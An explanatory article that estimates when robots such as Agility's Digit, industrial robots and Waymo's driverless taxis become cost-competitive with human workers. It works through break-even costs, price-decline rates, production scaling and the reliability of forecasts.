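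| How much Digit works | Hours a year | Cost at a person's speed | Cost at half a person's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour shift a week | 2,080 | $51 an hour | $103 an hour |
| Two 10-hour shifts, six days a week | 6,240 | $17 an hour | $34 an hour |

Agility compares these costs with a worker at $30.50 an hour, including benefits. If Digit worked as fast as a person, it would be cheaper once it worked more than about 68 hours a week. But Agility hasn't published how many boxes Digit moves in an hour, and JPMorgan estimates that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At half a person's speed, Digit would have to work about 135 of the 168 hours in a week to break even, not counting the cost of supervising it. A warehouse that runs only a day shift wouldn't save money with Digit at either speed.

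Agility estimates that its next robot will cost roughly $400,000 to run over five years, according to Minevich, or $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. On one shift, that is about a fifth less than its current robot costs. The estimate also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person.

A slow robot can be worth buying if it is cheap enough. Aitu estimates that its garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its present efficiency. Even running around the clock, the robot does at most about nine-tenths of one worker's job, so to meet that estimate it would have to cost less than about 16 months of that worker's pay, including installation and upkeep.

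### Is 40 years a good estimate?

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, according to 최. After 40 years at that rate, a robot would cost

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

or 30% of its present price. Anthropic's forecast therefore implies that robots have to become about 70% cheaper before they are competitive for 10% of tasks. The time this takes depends heavily on the rate.

| Annual fall in price | Years to reach 30% of today's price |
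|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 or 6 |

The gains are also small at first. A 20% price cut would raise the cost-competitive share of working hours from 0.3% to only 0.8%. If prices fall 3% a year, that cut takes about seven years, so little would have changed by 2033. Most of the increase to 10% would come later, when further price cuts make robots cost-competitive for much larger groups of tasks.

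The calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, as 中村 points out. If wages rise by 1% a year while robot prices fall by 3%, the price of a robot relative to a worker reaches the same level in about 30 years instead of 40. Rising wages shorten the wait by less if the robot needs a lot of supervision, because the supervisors' wages rise too.

AI for desk work could also make robots more competitive by raising the pay of manual workers. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, pay outside cognitive occupations is about a third higher than it would be without AI. Warehouse workers would then cost about $41 an hour in the Digit example, and the robot would break even at around 50 hours a week instead of 68. A forecast that treats desk work and manual work separately would miss this effect. The effect would reverse if enough office workers moved into warehouse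 jobs to lower pay there.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of physical work beyond robots' abilities has shrunk by about 2% a year. If they can't do 26% of physical work now, that share would take 34 years to fall to 13% at that rate. Most of this progress came before robot foundation models existed, so it is a weak guide to how quickly robots will improve. Still, it is a reason to doubt that they will gain the remaining skills within two or three years.

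Over the past 50 years, pay and employment fell more in jobs that are more exposed to robots than in other jobs. This is evidence that the index identifies vulnerable work, but it doesn't prove that robots caused the losses. These jobs may score high today because companies spent decades developing machines for them. Imports and simpler machines also removed many factory jobs over the same period.

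Forty years is a poor estimate of when robots will be doing 10% of today's human work, because developers are trying to reduce several costs besides the price of the robots. It would be reasonable if the only change were that robots kept getting cheaper at the old rate.

### What could break the trend

A robot can cost less per hour of work if it does more tasks. For example, a workshop might have ten manual tasks that each take four hours a week. A specialised robot would cost $30,000 per task, while a general-purpose robot that can do all ten would cost $100,000. Each robot would last five years.

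| | Ten specialised robots | One general-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours each robot works over five years | 1,040 | 10,400 |
| Price per hour of work | $29 | $10 |

The general-purpose robot costs more than three times as much as any of the others, but its price per hour is only a third of theirs. A trend based on past robot prices can't show this, because those robots mostly did one job each.

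Mass production could lower the price as well. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage were 20%, a 70% fall in price would take about five and a half doublings, or 44 times the number of robots made so far. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, says the Chinese company AGIBOT has reported making 20,000 robots, so it would need to reach about 880,000 for a 70% fall. Makers of ordinary industrial robots, with five million already at work, would need to make well over 200 million. Prices can fall much faster for new kinds of robot than for established ones because the first doublings come quickly. The 20% is an assumption, though, and making more robots doesn't do much to reduce the cost of installing and supervising them.

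AI could reduce some of the installation cost. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise had to get a commercially available robot dog to do various tasks. The team that could use Claude got more done in less time than the team that couldn't. By June 2026, a newer version of Claude, working without a team, had completed every task that at least one team had finished, at least ten times as fast, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving*. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, it was more than 18 times as fast as the team with Claude and more than 37 times as fast as the team without.

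The robot dog was already built and working, so Claude only had to connect to it and write code. Most work cells also need grippers, fixtures and safety equipment. If programming and design made up $40,000 of the $100,000 set-up cost in the welding example, and AI cut that part by 90%, the total would fall to $64,000. The plant would still have to weld 160,000 doors to break even.

More training data could make robots that learn their tasks faster and more reliable. A centre that opened in May 2026 in Cixi, in eastern China, has 40 robots practising tasks from nine local industries. Xinhua reports that the centre should eventually provide more than 90 hours of useful robot training a day, or about 33,000 hours a year. Figure used about 500 hours for its first Helix model. The centre's daily total is still little more than two hours for each robot.

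### What could slow robots down

Anthropic lists limits on what robots can do, customers' preferences and regulation as further barriers, so people may keep doing even the tasks for which robots are cost-competitive. For example, a nursing home might keep its care workers because residents prefer them, even if robots would cost less.

Integrating a robot may also remain slow and expensive even when the robot itself is cheap. Sartor and colleagues cite 2022 research by Berger and Armstrong on this barrier.

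Robots that work long shifts also wear out and overheat, and a humanoid's price per hour depends on how long it keeps working. O'Shei notes that a robot's switched-on time often includes pauses while it cools down, restarts or waits for an operator's help. If a robot is on for 20 hours a day but works without help for only 10, its price per useful hour is twice what it would be if it worked all 20.

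Similarly, a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues, also cited by Sartor and colleagues, found that only a minority of the visual tasks exposed to AI would be worth automating at current costs, even though AI that analyses images doesn't need a robot body.

### How many robots would it take?

IFR expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which adds up to about 2.9 million over the four years if growth is steady. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that one industrial robot does the work of about three people in the tasks it takes over. On that assumption, the robots installed in 2029 could do the work of about 2.4 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Some of those robots will replace worn-out ones, which takes no further work away from people.

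There are far fewer humanoids. China's government wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 of them by the end of 2026. If each worked two eight-hour shifts at half a person's speed, they would do the work of 10,000 of China's more than 100 million factory workers.

Production figures can exaggerate even this modest amount of work, since some robots are in storage, in research laboratories or under remote control. AGIBOT has proposed a better measure, which it calls Worken:

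output = robots in use × hours of autonomous work × output relative to a person

Suppose a company has made 20,000 robots, of which 10,000 are in use, and each works without help for four hours a day at half a person's speed. Together they would do 20,000 hours of human work a day, as much as 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures are invented, but they show how 20,000 robots could have less effect on employment than the closure of one large factory.

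Announced factory capacity is a particularly poor guide to how many robots will be working. In 2023, Agility announced a factory in Oregon that would eventually be able to make more than 10,000 robots a year. In the nearly three years since, its Digit robots have worked just over 65,000 hours at customers' sites. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so even if Digit is as fast as a person, the robots have done the work of 10 or 11 full-time workers over that period. The company's net sales in 2025 were $1.78 million, enough to lease about 17 robots for a year at its current price.

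However, robots could replace many workers quickly if production grew fast enough. Suppose that manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year, and that each does one person's work and never wears out. Robots can currently do as much of America's work as 54 million people do. If production grew by 9% a year, as IFR expects for industrial robots in 2026, making 54 million robots would take about 72 years. If production doubled every year, it would take 13 years, but the country would have only about 310,000 of these robots after the first five. Employment figures from the early 2030s might therefore show little effect, even if large job losses were only a few years away.

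### Driverless taxis and drivers' jobs

A machine can threaten an occupation such as driving without being general-purpose. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. These cars operate on streets, the hardest of the three settings in the Anthropic index.

This took more than a decade. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The company has since expanded to other cities.

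Self-driving cars have probably had only a small effect on the number of drivers so far. Alphabet said in April 2025 that Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour, or 80 a week, that equals the work of about 3,100 drivers. Waymo has grown since then, but even a million rides a week would equal the work of only 12,500 drivers. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living, and many more drive vans, buses and taxis.

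Losses on this scale would be hard to find in national statistics but could matter a good deal in the cities where Waymo operates. Most wouldn't appear in payroll figures either, because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed. A driver who gets fewer requests earns less per hour, and may switch to delivering food without being counted as having lost a job. But cheaper or more convenient taxis could attract new passengers, so not every driverless ride replaces one that a person would have driven. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars.

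Taxi drivers are exposed to automation because driving is most of their job. Delivery drivers are somewhat better protected, since someone still has to carry the parcel up the stairs. Replacing them would take a robot as well as a driverless van, so a company would again have to pay for two machines to replace one person.

### Why people disagree about the timing

Lou, who sells robots, expects companies to test them on single processes until 2028, then start using them together on several tasks and on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. This forecast is fairly cautious for a robot maker, since robot makers tend to expect rapid progress, and it is consistent with the narrow jobs that humanoids do in factories today. Lou also says that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace, so the first robots in that industry may mostly fill vacancies.

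Some earlier forecasts were much too optimistic. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Companies that need investors and customers have good reason to publicise early dates, so their forecasts deserve less weight than their sales or the hours their robots have worked.

AI researchers have less to sell, but their forecasts haven't been reliable either. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked hundreds of them when machines would have an even chance of matching people at various tasks. The typical answer was about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and 2026 for writing a high-school essay. Language models could write such essays by about 2023, earlier than forecast. Laundry has taken longer than forecast, and in September 2026 Figure's robot still took more than five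 minutes to fold four towels.

Researchers' forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. A year earlier, the forecast for occupations had been 2164. Because the forecasts vary this much, they are a poor basis for career decisions, such as whether to train as an electrician.

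Sceptics often accept that humanoids will improve but doubt that companies will want them. Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, argues that simpler automation is often cheaper than a humanoid. Digit's price, about $229,000 for two years including the set-up fee, gives his argument some support. For the same money, a warehouse that moves boxes along the same route all day might be able to buy a conveyor that lasts for many years.

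The argument is weaker where the work keeps changing. A conveyor can't unload a truck in the morning and stack shelves in the afternoon, and the warehouse would have to rebuild it whenever the layout changed. Armstrong's point is also only about which machine an employer buys, and the workers who carried the boxes can lose their jobs to either kind.

Humanoids are unlikely to cause large national job losses by 2030, because companies haven't built enough of them and those in use are mostly slow. Specialised machines are a more immediate threat to some drivers, packers and warehouse workers. Job losses in the 2030s will depend largely on whether robots can work at a person's speed with one supervisor for every 20 machines. If they can, even Digit's present lease price would be competitive for any warehouse that runs two shifts, and the 40-year forecast would probably be far too long.
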